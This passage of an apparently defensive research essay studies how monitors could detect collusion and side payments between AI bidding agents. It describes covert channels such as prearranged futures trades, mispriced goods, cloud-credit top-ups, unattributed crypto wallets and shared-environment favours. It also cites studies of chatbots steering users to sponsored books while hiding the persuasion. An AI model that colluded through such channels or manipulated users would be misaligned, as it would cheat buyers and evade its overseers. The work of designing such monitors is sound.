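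Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect on people. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. In the last column, anyone who noticed no promotion counts as zero.

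| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

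Persuasion affected choices far more than placement did, and the labels did not significantly reduce its effect. It is less clear that the choices harmed anyone. When participants were offered a dollar in place of their book, similar shares of all five groups kept the book. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5 percentage points fewer of those the chatbot had tried to persuade did so. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) likewise notes that, in research on shopping agents more generally, the product a model selects does not show how much the user benefits.

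Some models favour AI even when no sponsor is involved. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary that models predicted by about 10%, with every other detail the same. In one study in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models favoured the option aligned with themselves 65.6% of the time. In the *AI-AI Bias* (2024) experiment, models mostly preferred products and papers whose descriptions were written by a language model.

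These preferences may not be worth much money. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models strongly favoured well-known brands when products were otherwise identical, but not when the products differed in quality. If a preference for other AI systems works the same way, it would settle ties but not lead B to give up a profitable contract.

All of these studies show favouritism or obedience to an operator, but none shows an exchange. In an exchange, the agent steers the purchase to get something from the seller, and the seller provides it to get the purchase steered. Salvi and colleagues told the models what to promote, and no seller could offer them more.

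The closest example to a kickback comes from a simulated travel agency. In *TourMart* (Liu, 2026), a language model recommended trips to simulated travellers, knowing that the agency earned commission on each booking. Travellers running on one model accepted 7.7 percentage points more of these recommendations than of plain factual descriptions of the same trips. The difference was 3.5 points for travellers running on another model. It may partly reflect ordinary salesmanship, because the plain descriptions left out all sales language. Liu also chose trips that the travellers were close to accepting or rejecting, where a message has most effect. No hotel or airline negotiated with the agent over payment for more bookings.

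Baltaji and Varshney's bribery game is closer to an exchange, because members who made the leader an offer received lighter fines. But the points went directly to the leader rather than through a principal.

### Agents that hire people

An agent can also send money to people by hiring them. If A hired B's principal, or someone whom B's principal would otherwise have to pay, the wage could include a reward for B's withdrawal. The auction platform would have no record of the payment, but the marketplace where A posted the job might.

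Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied one such marketplace, RentAHuman.ai, which launched in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people. Of the 303 job posts they collected that month, 99 came through channels meant for software. People may have posted some of those 99 using the same tools, and agents that used the website through a browser would have looked like people. The median price was $25 per worker.

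The marketplace's records did not reliably show who was paying whom. All 99 posts carried the label "human". Of the 37 jobs marked completed, 35 listed no worker, because a poster could close a job by hand. A monitor would therefore need payment records as well as job listings.

The study found fraud and other misuse, but it did not look for side payments between agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions against generalising from the study's figures until researchers repeat it on other platforms and at other times.

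### One owner behind both agents

If one company owns both principals, B needs no payment, because the owner earns 30 more when B withdraws. No money has to pass between the two subsidiaries either.

Partial ownership has a weaker effect. Suppose B's principal owns a fifth of A's principal. If B's withdrawal raises A's earnings by 30, 6 of that belongs to B's principal. The stake works like concern for A's welfare with a *w* of 0.2, so keeping B honest takes a reward of at least 6, however wasteful the monitor makes transfers.

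An investor with shares in both firms also gains if they collude. But B will act on that only if its instructions, or the managers who write them, give weight to the investor's other holdings.

Ownership was also part of the problem in insurance. Spitzer told the Senate that brokers partly owned or ran many of the new offshore insurers, and that some invested in the reinsurers to which they steered business. In online retail, Amazon sells goods and also runs the BuyBox, the algorithm that picks a seller for each product. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that the BuyBox heavily favours products that Amazon sells or ships, whereas language models choosing among the same sellers gave more weight to ratings and price. An agent that works only for the buyer could therefore counteract some of this favouritism.

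*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant should not work on commission for a merchant, and that brands that want to sell through AI should use a separate agent with an openly commercial role.

### What would a monitor need to see?

To find the data sale, a monitor would need to know what the two principals buy from each other. It would also need to know which other companies their owners control, because A's principal could buy the data from a sister company of B's principal.

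The purchase shows only that A's principal paid 35. To recognise 15 of that as a side payment, the monitor must know that the data was worth 20. Assets that trade on a public exchange have a market price, but private data usually does not. If honest buyers have paid anything from 15 to 40 for similar data, a price of 35 does not by itself prove a side payment. It becomes more suspicious if A's principal pays B's principal more than it pays other suppliers, and only after B withdraws from auctions.

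In the lysine case the price could be normal, so the monitor would have needed to ask why a producer was buying from a rival something that it made itself. A broken plant or a distant customer could innocently explain such a purchase, but those explanations would be hard to believe if the amounts matched each firm's distance from its quota.

With AI agents, a monitor may be able to find out what a principal would otherwise have paid. Liu gave the same simulated traveller the same trip twice and changed only the message. A monitor with access to A's model, instructions and logs could similarly rerun the packaging purchase with the sellers' names removed. If A then chose the supplier at 100, the monitor would have good evidence that the seller's identity was worth 15 to A. It would not know why, since A might have learned from experience that B's principal delivers on time.

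All of this works only on purchases that somebody has recorded, and finding those that nobody recorded requires a separate test.

### Who may collect these records?

These records are sensitive because a firm's purchases reveal its suppliers, costs and plans, and a person's can reveal an illness or a religion. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* raises a similar worry about marketplaces where agents hire people, which need to verify the workers' proof of work without invasive surveillance.

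The monitor may also have no right to the records. A platform can require bidders to share their records as a condition of entry, but it has no contract with their parent companies or suppliers. Public authorities can demand much more once they have grounds for suspicion. Spitzer's office sent Marsh a subpoena three days after the anonymous letter arrived, but without the letter it might not have known what to ask for.

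Publishing records of purchases between bidders could help colluders, just as a public bid log can. Idowu and colleagues cite a case in which the European Commission made container shipping companies stop signalling price rises to each other through public announcements. The records should therefore go to the monitor and not to the other bidders.

Companies that follow the international accounting standard IAS 24 already have to disclose some of this information, because they must report their dealings with related parties, such as their owners, subsidiaries and senior managers. But two firms do not count as related merely because they do business with each other, so the standard would not cover the data sale between A's principal and B's.

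The Marsh settlement, *Agreement Between the Attorney General of the State of New York* (2005), went further. Before committing a client to a policy, Marsh had to tell the client in writing about every quote it had sought or received and everything it would earn from the sale. It also had to disclose any stake in or contract with the insurers under consideration. A similar rule for auctions would require bidders to declare any stakes in or contracts with each other. The data sale would then be on record, and the bidders could keep the rest of their accounts private.

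A bidder could still lie in its declaration, and an honest declaration does not help if nobody acts on it. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Broker Compensation Deals Probed* (2004), risk managers at client companies complained about brokers' fees in 1998, and the controversy died down when the large brokerages agreed to disclose them. Six years later Spitzer still found widespread steering and described the payments as undisclosed or poorly disclosed. The settlement went beyond disclosure. It banned Marsh from taking contingent commissions and had New York's insurance regulator examine the firm every year for five years at Marsh's expense.

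## How can value pass through outside markets and services?

A rule requiring bidders to declare their contracts with each other would not reveal a payment made through a futures exchange or a cloud provider, because A's principal and B's principal would have no such contract.

The platform could try to close these routes by cutting its agents off from the outside economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is how much events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa. Giving agents their own currency is one way to reduce permeability. But they argue that the currency would still have to connect with ordinary markets, because "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless".

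If the auction platform paid A in credits that bought nothing elsewhere, A's principal would have no reason to want the contract. If the principal can turn the credits into money, it can also spend money for B's benefit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest some human oversight of exchanges between agent currencies and ordinary ones, but A's principal could pay B from funds that never passed through the platform. They also point out that no single actor controls permeability, because it depends on everyone's choices.

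Some payments between agents for giving way are desirable. In one of their scenarios, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date, and one yields in return for agent currency from the other. In the auction, A similarly pays B to give way, but B's withdrawal costs the buyer 30, whereas the holiday payment may simply settle who wants the room more. If the two assistants had been bidding up the price of the room, the hotel would lose money when one withdrew and would have a complaint like the buyer's.

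### Trades that one side means to lose

In a prearranged trade, two parties agree on a deal privately and then carry it out on a public exchange as if they had met there by chance. US regulators call this a "money pass" when its purpose is to move money from one account to the other. Suppose A's principal sells B's principal a futures contract (an agreement to buy or sell something later at a fixed price) at 85 and buys it back at 100. Neither holds a contract at the end, but B's principal has gained 15 from A's principal, and their accounts record this as a trading profit and a trading loss.

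The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, has brought cases of this kind. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Illinois Orders Matthew J. Marcus and His California Company* (2016) announced a $250,000 penalty for a money pass that used futures on single companies' shares. According to FindKnowDo's *Consent Order Settles CFTC Charges over "Money Pass Scheme"*, the complaint alleged that the company's owner moved at least $390,000 from an account in the name of a Canadian law firm to his own company through 1,248 trades. Traders often lose the average amount moved per trade, a little over $300, but one account's repeated losses to the same counterparty are much harder to explain.

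The exchange can see that pattern because it records the accounts, price and time of every trade, and the brokers know who opened the accounts. The auction platform can't see the exchange's or the brokers' records. The exchange knows nothing about the auction, but US law prohibits fictitious and non-competitive futures trades whatever the money is for, so the CFTC can punish the payment without finding the favour.

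The CFTC has penalized traders over fairly small numbers of trades. The CFTC (2023) imposed a $300,000 penalty and six-month bans on a trader for 33 fictitious sales of 410 futures contracts on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The CFTC (2020) imposed a $150,000 penalty over six prearranged trades, and CME, which had run a parallel inquiry, added a $30,000 fine and a ten-day suspension. The 2020 case concerned wash sales, in which a trader in effect deals with itself, but an exchange would look for prearranged trades between two parties in the same records. A list of CFTC releases includes a larger penalty, a December 2016 court order for more than $1.2 million against Yumin Li and a company called Kering Capital for prearranged trading fraud. These cases don't show how many such trades go unnoticed.

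A busy exchange can weaken this channel even if it doesn't detect the transfers. Any trader who sees an offer to sell at 85 when the price is 100 will want to take it, and if a stranger takes it first, A's principal loses 15 and B's principal gains nothing. If B's principal gets 60% of such offers, *k* is 0.6 before fees, and the reward that keeps B honest falls from 30 to 18.

### Real goods at false prices

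Value can pass through ordinary trade in goods in a similar way. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, described this in a 2006 report, *Trade-Based Money Laundering*. Traders can misstate the price, quantity or quality of a shipment, or invoice for it more than once. In one of FATF's examples, an exporter ships a million items worth $2 each but charges only $1 each. The importer pays $1 million, sells the goods for $2 million and keeps the difference.

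In that example, the money and the value move in opposite directions. If A's principal sold B's principal goods worth 100 for 85, the bank would see B's side paying A's side. A monitor that searched only for payments from the winning bidder to the losing one would miss the transfer.

Several organisations hold parts of the record. The two firms have the invoice and the bank has the payment. If the goods cross a border, customs has a declaration of their value, and the carrier may know their weight. If only the price is false, these records can all agree. A customs officer who knows what such goods usually cost might still notice the false price, but would have no reason to connect the shipment with an auction.

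Also, laundering checks try to find money that came from crime, whereas A's principal may have earned its 15 honestly. A bank that asked where the money came from would then get a satisfactory answer.

Digital goods remove some of these records, since no carrier weighs a file and no port inspects it. They also make overpayment harder to interpret, because AI agents sometimes overpay by mistake. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that had a wallet and could buy information for financial decisions. When a seller asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 encounters. If A pays B's principal twice for the same data, the second payment may therefore be a bribe to B or the same kind of mistake.

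The benchmark found these errors by matching each charge to the seller's quote, the delivery and the agent's own expense report. An auction platform would normally not have any of these records.

### Paying someone else's bill

Computing time is an obvious thing for A to buy for B, since agents use it constantly. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that developers increasingly give agents their own budgets for computing power, live web data and code tools. *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (FintecDaily, 2026), a Chinese trade press article, reports that agents' largest category of purchases is inference, which means running an AI model to get an answer.

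Suppose A's principal pays a cloud provider 15 to top up B's account. The provider has a record of who paid and whose account received the credit. The card company's record shows only that A's principal bought computing time, an ordinary purchase for a firm that runs AI agents. The auction platform has neither record, and the two principals have not dealt with each other.

The credit is worth 15 to B's principal only if the principal would have bought that much computing time anyway. If the principal needs only 10 and cannot sell the rest, *k* is 10/15, or about 0.67. Credits that users can resell are nearly as good as money. Tying credits to one account therefore makes them less useful for side payments, but also less useful to a company that wants to pass unused credits to a contractor.

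A could instead buy the answer from the model and send it to B. The provider would then have no record of B, and the transfer would look like a message between two agents. The answer would still be a payment if B needed it for its other work.

### What games show about one-sided records

Online games are closer to sealed economies than most markets are, but players still trade across the boundary. A buyer can pay a seller real money through a website, and the seller's character then hands over the game's currency inside the game. Most operators forbid this practice, called real-money trading.

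The operator can log every transfer in its game, so its ledger may have no gaps. The ledger shows a character giving 10,000 gold coins to a stranger and receiving nothing. The cash payment for the coins is in the records of a bank or payment company, which don't identify either character.

A gift with nothing in return is therefore a weak clue, because friends help each other and many players move things between their own characters. An operator has better evidence when one character gives large sums to hundreds of strangers, a pattern professional sellers produce because they need many customers. A search for that pattern would probably miss a side payment, which might happen only once, between two parties with many honest reasons to deal with each other.

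Operators can also move the cash half of the trade onto their own books. In 2015 Blizzard, the company behind *World of Warcraft*, began selling a token that players could buy with real money and sell to other players for gold. Blizzard has a record of both halves of those trades, but outside sellers can still offer gold for less.

### How much do AI agents pay now?

Many of the payments researchers can observe use x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. An agent asks a server for something, and the server replies with a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and an intermediary called a facilitator posts it to a blockchain. Nearly all the payments are in USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar.

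The blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on one blockchain, Base, by the end of September 2026. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, attributes the count to the firm's report *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*. Grigera Naón reports that the total was about 1,500 in mid-2025 and that more than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

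TRM Labs, another analytics firm, reached a much more sceptical conclusion. Its report, *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), counted 198.9 million payments worth about $52.7 million on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains. The two firms roughly agree on how much money moved, since FintecDaily gives a total of over $50 million once other blockchains are included, but they differ on what the payments represent. Chainalysis studied x402 because its designers built it for commerce between agents. Hodge points out that the protocol doesn't require an agent, and that an ordinary script leaves an identical record.

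Hodge first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million, about half the total. Hodge then applied a permissive test, which counted payers as possible agents if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. A strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Payers who passed the permissive test accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money (about $1.9 million), and those who passed the strict test accounted for 0.6% (about $150,000). Hodge acknowledges that the true figure could be higher, because an agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price would look like a script.

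Two other counts used different rules. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 280 days of payments on Base. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on work with the data firm Artemis, excluded payments that Artemis had identified as tests or wash activity.

| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, as Ishtiaque reports it | Base, to September 2026 | 138.5 million | not given |
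| Hodge, for TRM Labs | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Visa | x402 without identified wash and test activity, to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

A looser counting rule can give a much larger total. Bitquery, which also analyses blockchains, counted $2.59 billion in August 2026 alone, but 88% of that went through one contract that moves funds between blockchains.

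Any careful estimate of the agents' own share is small. Hodge puts it at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. One losing bidder in the British demolition case received more than £500,000. A payment that large would be obvious among sums like these if a monitor could separate the agents' payments from everything else. But Hodge's two estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, so a monitor can't currently make that separation.

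Tiny payments can also add up. Bitquery followed one wallet that bought from the same seller about three times a second for 52 days, at roughly 0.7 cents each time. The wallet spent about $1,800 a day, and nobody approved the individual purchases. Hodge observes that payments like these exceed almost every limit on number while staying under almost every limit on value, so controls designed for human customers do not fit them. A monthly limit on the total that one wallet can send another would at least apply to the accumulated amount.

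### Whose wallet is it?

Anyone can look up a payment on a public blockchain and see the two wallets, the amount and the time, but the blockchain does not show who uses either wallet. If A's wallet sends 15 to B's, the auction platform can see the transfer but cannot tell that one bidder paid another until somebody connects the wallets to the bidders.

Public registries let people declare that a wallet belongs to their agent, but Hodge notes that registration is voluntary and that most participants don't register. Shared escrow accounts add a further difficulty, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of one such registry. Some payments go into escrow first, and the account later releases the money to the service provider in a separate transfer, typically to an address that no agent has registered.

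Even identifying the wallet does not establish who is responsible. When a purchase goes wrong, Visa notes that the blame could fall on the seller, the model's developer, the agent's platform or the user who gave the agent its instructions, and it finds no clear precedent for choosing among them.

Researchers can sometimes work out which wallets belong together. Ling and colleagues linked wallets that had received their money from the same source, often in identical amounts, or whose addresses shared an improbable pattern. They followed the money through each group and classed 21.2% of the payments as fictitious, because a wallet had paid itself or the money had circulated in a fully closed group. Another 63.8% stayed within a linked group that was not fully closed. The remaining 15.0% reached a wallet outside any group they could identify.

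In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent 98% of the money it received back to the original funder. The facilitator paid the network fees, so inflating the number of payments cost the group very little. Ling and colleagues make no claim about intent, and they warn that a shared source of funds does not prove shared control. A legitimate company that manages wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account.

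They also tested whether timing could distinguish the groups. Scripts run all night, while payments that people initiate tend to cluster at certain hours. A randomly chosen payer from the advertised services has a stronger daily rhythm than one from the fictitious group 85% of the time. The figure is 78% when the comparison is with payers in the linked groups that were not fully closed. Guessing would score 50%. These error rates are tolerable for estimating how much traffic is artificial but much too high for accusing a particular wallet. An agent that works through the night for an honest client would also look artificial.

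The larger problem is that this method is designed to find money that comes back to the payer. Ling and colleagues' main test of whether a payment is economically real is whether the value reaches somebody outside the payer's control. A side payment passes this test because B's principal is independent and keeps the 15. It would end up in the unattributed 15%, alongside honest purchases. The blockchain cannot help to separate the two, because it records only the transfer and not whether B's principal delivered a service in return.

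Some payments between agents don't appear on the blockchain. The Machine Payments Protocol, a newer system from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, can settle in ordinary currency as well as in digital tokens. Dune, a blockchain data provider, tracks only the protocol's on-chain payments.

Businesses that exchange tokens for ordinary money are best placed to name a wallet's owner, because many of them have to check their customers' identities. Ling and colleagues found three wallets that had paid themselves 27 million times, and traced their first funds to two large cryptocurrency exchanges, Binance and Gate. A public authority may be able to make an exchange reveal a customer's name. If an investigator learns that a wallet belongs to B's principal, they can use the blockchain to see every payment the wallet has received, including those made before anyone suspected B.

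## When is a change to a shared environment a payment?

In one of the opening examples, A repaired software that both agents use and saved B 15. No money moved, so no bank, exchange or blockchain recorded the repair. Whoever hosts the software may have a log of it, but the log would show only that A fixed something it uses itself. The repair counts as a payment only if it left B better off and A made it because B withdrew from the auction.

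### Traces in a shared medium

Agents can coordinate by changing their surroundings, without sending each other messages. Biologists call this stigmergy, a term from Grassé's 1959 work on termites. A termite drops a pellet of soil, and the growing pile prompts other termites to add to it, so they build a nest without any termite directing the work.

*Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems* (Paredes García, 2026) describes coordination through a shared medium as a loop. One agent acts and changes the medium, which could be a nest, a database or a shared folder. Another agent observes the medium and responds, and its response changes the medium again. A trace is any change that can affect what an agent later observes.

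A trace may fade, like an ant's scent trail, or last until somebody changes it, like a file. A stored result that expires after an hour is worth something to B only if B needs it within that hour. Paredes García also covers resources that only one agent can claim at a time, such as a reservation. A can help B by giving up its claim, which leaves no trace except that the claim is gone.

A trace can also be a plain message, such as a note in a shared folder telling B when to withdraw. To find payments among the traces, a monitor needs to know what each one is worth to B.

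### How much does B gain?

B's attainable value, *V<sub>B</sub>*, is the most that B can expect to earn from a given situation if it acts as well as it can. The benefit of A's act is the difference that the act makes to this value:

benefit = *V<sub>B</sub>*(after A's act) − *V<sub>B</sub>*(baseline)

The baseline is the situation the monitor compares with, such as the one in which A did nothing.

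Suppose a customer will pay B 40 for a report. B has to spend 15 on a computation and 5 on everything else, so it can earn 20. A has already run the same computation for its own work and leaves the result in a folder that both agents use. B can now earn 35, so the benefit to B is 15.

The benefit to B can be less than the cost it saves. If the customer would pay only 12, B would turn the job down without A's result and earn nothing. With the result, B can do the job for 5 and earn 7. The result is therefore worth only 7 to B, although the computation costs 15 to run.

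A loses almost nothing by sharing the result, as with a customer list, so even a reward of 30, the whole stake, may not keep B honest. If A has a collection of finished results worth 50 to B, it can offer B more than the stake and lose little, unless it could have sold them. The monitor therefore has to consider how much B could use as well as how much A would be willing to spend.

The idea of attainable value comes from research on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because the vase is in its way. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, discourage such damage by giving an agent extra goals that it does not pursue but should remain able to pursue. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is the sum, over these goals, of

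|*Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅)|

Here *Q<sub>i</sub>* is how well the agent could still do on goal *i* after the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. In simple simulated worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects.

Turner and colleagues measure the acting agent's own prospects, while Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, look at other agents' prospects. In one of their examples, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it all day after finishing with it, so nobody else can use it. *Be Considerate* adds the other agents' expected returns to the acting agent's reward, so that it takes such effects into account. The agent only needs to know how likely the others are to have various goals, not exactly what they want. A monitor could estimate a change's value to B in the same way. If there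 is a 60% chance that B needs a computation worth 15, leaving the result is worth 9 to B on average.

These measures were designed mainly with harm in mind, so they need some changes before they can detect payments. One formula from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gives no credit for leaving others better off than they were at the start. Turner and colleagues' penalty counts gains and losses alike, so a repair and an act of sabotage can receive the same penalty. Using randomly generated goals would also work poorly, because a change useful only to B would hardly affect most of them.

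### Better off than what?

Whether a change counts as a benefit can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines and shows how the simpler two go wrong.

Comparing the current state with the starting state attributes to the agent changes that it did not cause. In one example, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer in a sushi restaurant. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent penalised for irreversible changes takes it off the belt before the customer can eat it.

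Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this mistake but creates another. For example, an agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the unbroken vase counts as a side effect. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to break, which removes the side effect.

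Turner and colleagues' solution, the stepwise inaction baseline, compares each act only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized once for each effect and has no reason to undo it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the same baseline for an agent that considers others.

All three baselines give a benefit of 15 when A leaves a finished computation and nothing else changes. They give different benefits when A clears a queue that it helped to fill. Suppose A and B share a machine that runs jobs in order, and B has a job to run on Tuesday. On Monday morning other users' jobs fill the queue, and B can expect to earn 25. That evening A adds a large batch of jobs. Overnight the other users unexpectedly cancel theirs, so by Tuesday only A's batch is left in the queue, and B can expect to earn 20. A then cancels the batch, which raises B's expected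 earnings to 35.

| Baseline | B's value under the baseline | Benefit of cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| The queue on Monday morning | 25 | 10 |
| A never used the machine | 35 | 0 |
| A does nothing on Tuesday | 20 | 15 |
| A follows a rule to cancel jobs it doesn't need | 35 | 0 |

Under the first baseline, A gets credit for what the other users did. The second shows that A has only undone its own harm. The third shows what B stands to gain on Tuesday. If A offers to cancel the batch in return for B's withdrawal, B gains 15 by agreeing, even though A created the problem. The offer is closer to extortion than to a gift, but it gives B the same reason to withdraw as a gift would. A monitor that uses the third baseline should therefore also record that A's batch left B 15 worse off on Monday. Otherwise A could look generous by repeatedly blocking the queue and clearing it.

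The fourth baseline depends on what people expect of A. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues that the default for such comparisons need not be inaction, since a doctor, for example, may want to compare one treatment with another.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives the example of a customer who leaves no tip. This plausibly harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but it does not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. Likewise, if A leaves its finished computations in the shared folder every week, B can count on them, and this week's result gives B no more than it already expected.

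A monitor also has to look far enough ahead. If A starts a computation on Monday that will finish on Wednesday, the folder looks the same just before and just after A's act, and the result appears while A is doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues handle such delays by projecting forward with and without the act and comparing what happens in each case.

### Does the benefit depend on the favour?

A benefit is a payment only if A provides it in return for a favour. The size of the payment is therefore the difference that B's decision makes:

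payment = *V<sub>B</sub>*(what A does if B withdraws) − *V<sub>B</sub>*(what A does if B keeps bidding)

Only A's response should differ between the two terms, so neither includes what B gains or loses from the auction itself. If A would cancel its batch only if B withdraws, the payment is 35 − 20, or 15. If A would cancel it either way, the payment is 0. The formula no longer needs a separate baseline, because any baseline common to both terms cancels out, but the monitor has to know what A would have done if B had decided differently.

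A single observation cannot show that a change to a shared environment was a payment. Suppose B withdraws on Monday and a finished computation worth 15 appears in the shared folder on Tuesday. A may have put it there to repay B, or A may store all its results there for its own use or to share them with everyone. The monitor doesn't know whether A would have done the same if B had bid.

A payment is easier to identify when the agents interact repeatedly. Suppose the monitor observes 40 auctions and B withdraws from half of them. A leaves a useful result after 18 of the 20 withdrawals but after only 4 of the 20 auctions in which B bids. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap. If nothing else explains it, withdrawing raises the probability of a useful result by 0.7. Since each result is worth 15 to B, withdrawing brings B an extra 10.5 on average.

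However, the pattern might arise without a deal, because A wins more often when B withdraws, and the contract may require A to run computations that B also needs. The monitor can check this by looking at auctions that A won even though B bid. If A leaves results just as often after those wins, winning the contract explains the pattern better than a deal with B does.

A monitor could get stronger evidence by running a simulated auction in which it tells some copies of A that B withdrew and others that B was outbid. Everything else, including A's victory, would be the same. If the copies helped B only when told that B withdrew, the help would depend on the favour. On a live platform, the operator could sometimes hide from A why B was absent and check whether A still helped B after B withdrew.

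Neither method is conclusive. A pair that deals only once leaves no pattern to study, and A may behave differently if it recognises a simulation. The monitor should also check whether B expected the help. Unexpected help cannot have persuaded B to withdraw, although it might persuade B to withdraw next time.

### Agents that used each other's notes

Agents can give each other essential help without intending to. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, put four agents in each simulated world and gave each a short arithmetic task. Two of the tasks were halves of the same problem. In one world, for example, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and another those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither agent had the other's number. The other two agents could complete their tasks alone.

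The agents could list, read and write entries in a shared store. Their instructions described it only as "a persistent key/value store attached to this workspace" that would save them from repeating work, and told each agent to "check your workspace again before submitting". Nothing indicated to them that other agents existed, and the entries did not show who had written them.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly in 50 worlds each. Joint success means that the two agents that each had half of the problem both submitted the right answer. The table omits worlds excluded for invalid replies or technical errors.

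| Model | Worlds in which an agent read another's entry | Worlds with joint success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
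| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The models differed mainly in whether they wrote down their intermediate results. Gemini 3.7 Flash never did, so its agents had no saved results to find. When an agent's list showed an entry by another agent, at least one agent almost always read such an entry.

A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without seeing the original code. With the original instructions, the pattern was broadly the same, although GPT-5.4 mini agents read each other's entries less often and formatting errors ruined nearly all the GPT-5.4 worlds. With the second researcher's own wording, joint success was less common, and GPT-6 Astra achieved it in only 13 of 50 worlds.

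Both researchers then varied the store and the instructions. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, with the original version first and the rebuilt one second. Each figure is out of 50 worlds.

| Store | Told to check again | An agent with half of the problem wrote an entry | An agent read another's entry | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
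| Shared | No | 28 / 23 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Private | Yes | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Private | No | 27 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Giving each agent a private store eliminated joint success, so the agents must have been getting the missing values from the shared one. Removing the instruction to check again had almost the same effect, because every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and its partner usually wrote something one step later. Nearly every agent that had the instruction looked again and found the partner's value. Without it, no agent looked again after its partner had written, and fewer agents wrote anything.

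Models that rarely succeeded could still use a value that was already in the store. When the researchers put both halves there beforehand, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 of 50 worlds in one version and all 50 in the other, and Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in all 50 in both.

Each agent benefited from its partner's entry, because it could not work out the answer without it, but neither entry was a favour done in return for the other. In the digit-sum world, the two agents saved their halves three seconds apart, before either had seen anything from the other, and each would have saved its half whatever the other did. The log would still look like a trade to a monitor, because it shows each agent leaving exactly what the other needed and then collecting what the other had left.

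Abrahamsson and colleagues also point out that GPT-6 Astra agents wrote about as often in private stores as in shared ones. This is weaker evidence about motives than it may seem, because the agents could not tell which kind of store they had. The agents' reasoning is more informative. Of the 381 agents in the original version that had half of a problem and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents in that group did. The experiment therefore shows useful information passing between agents, but not payment.

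A monitor should not treat every read as help. In the digit-sum world, the two agents with separate tasks saved their answers under the same name, so the second agent's answer overwrote the first's. The first agent read the entry back, saw that it was wrong for its own task and submitted its original answer.

### Exchange or shared purpose?

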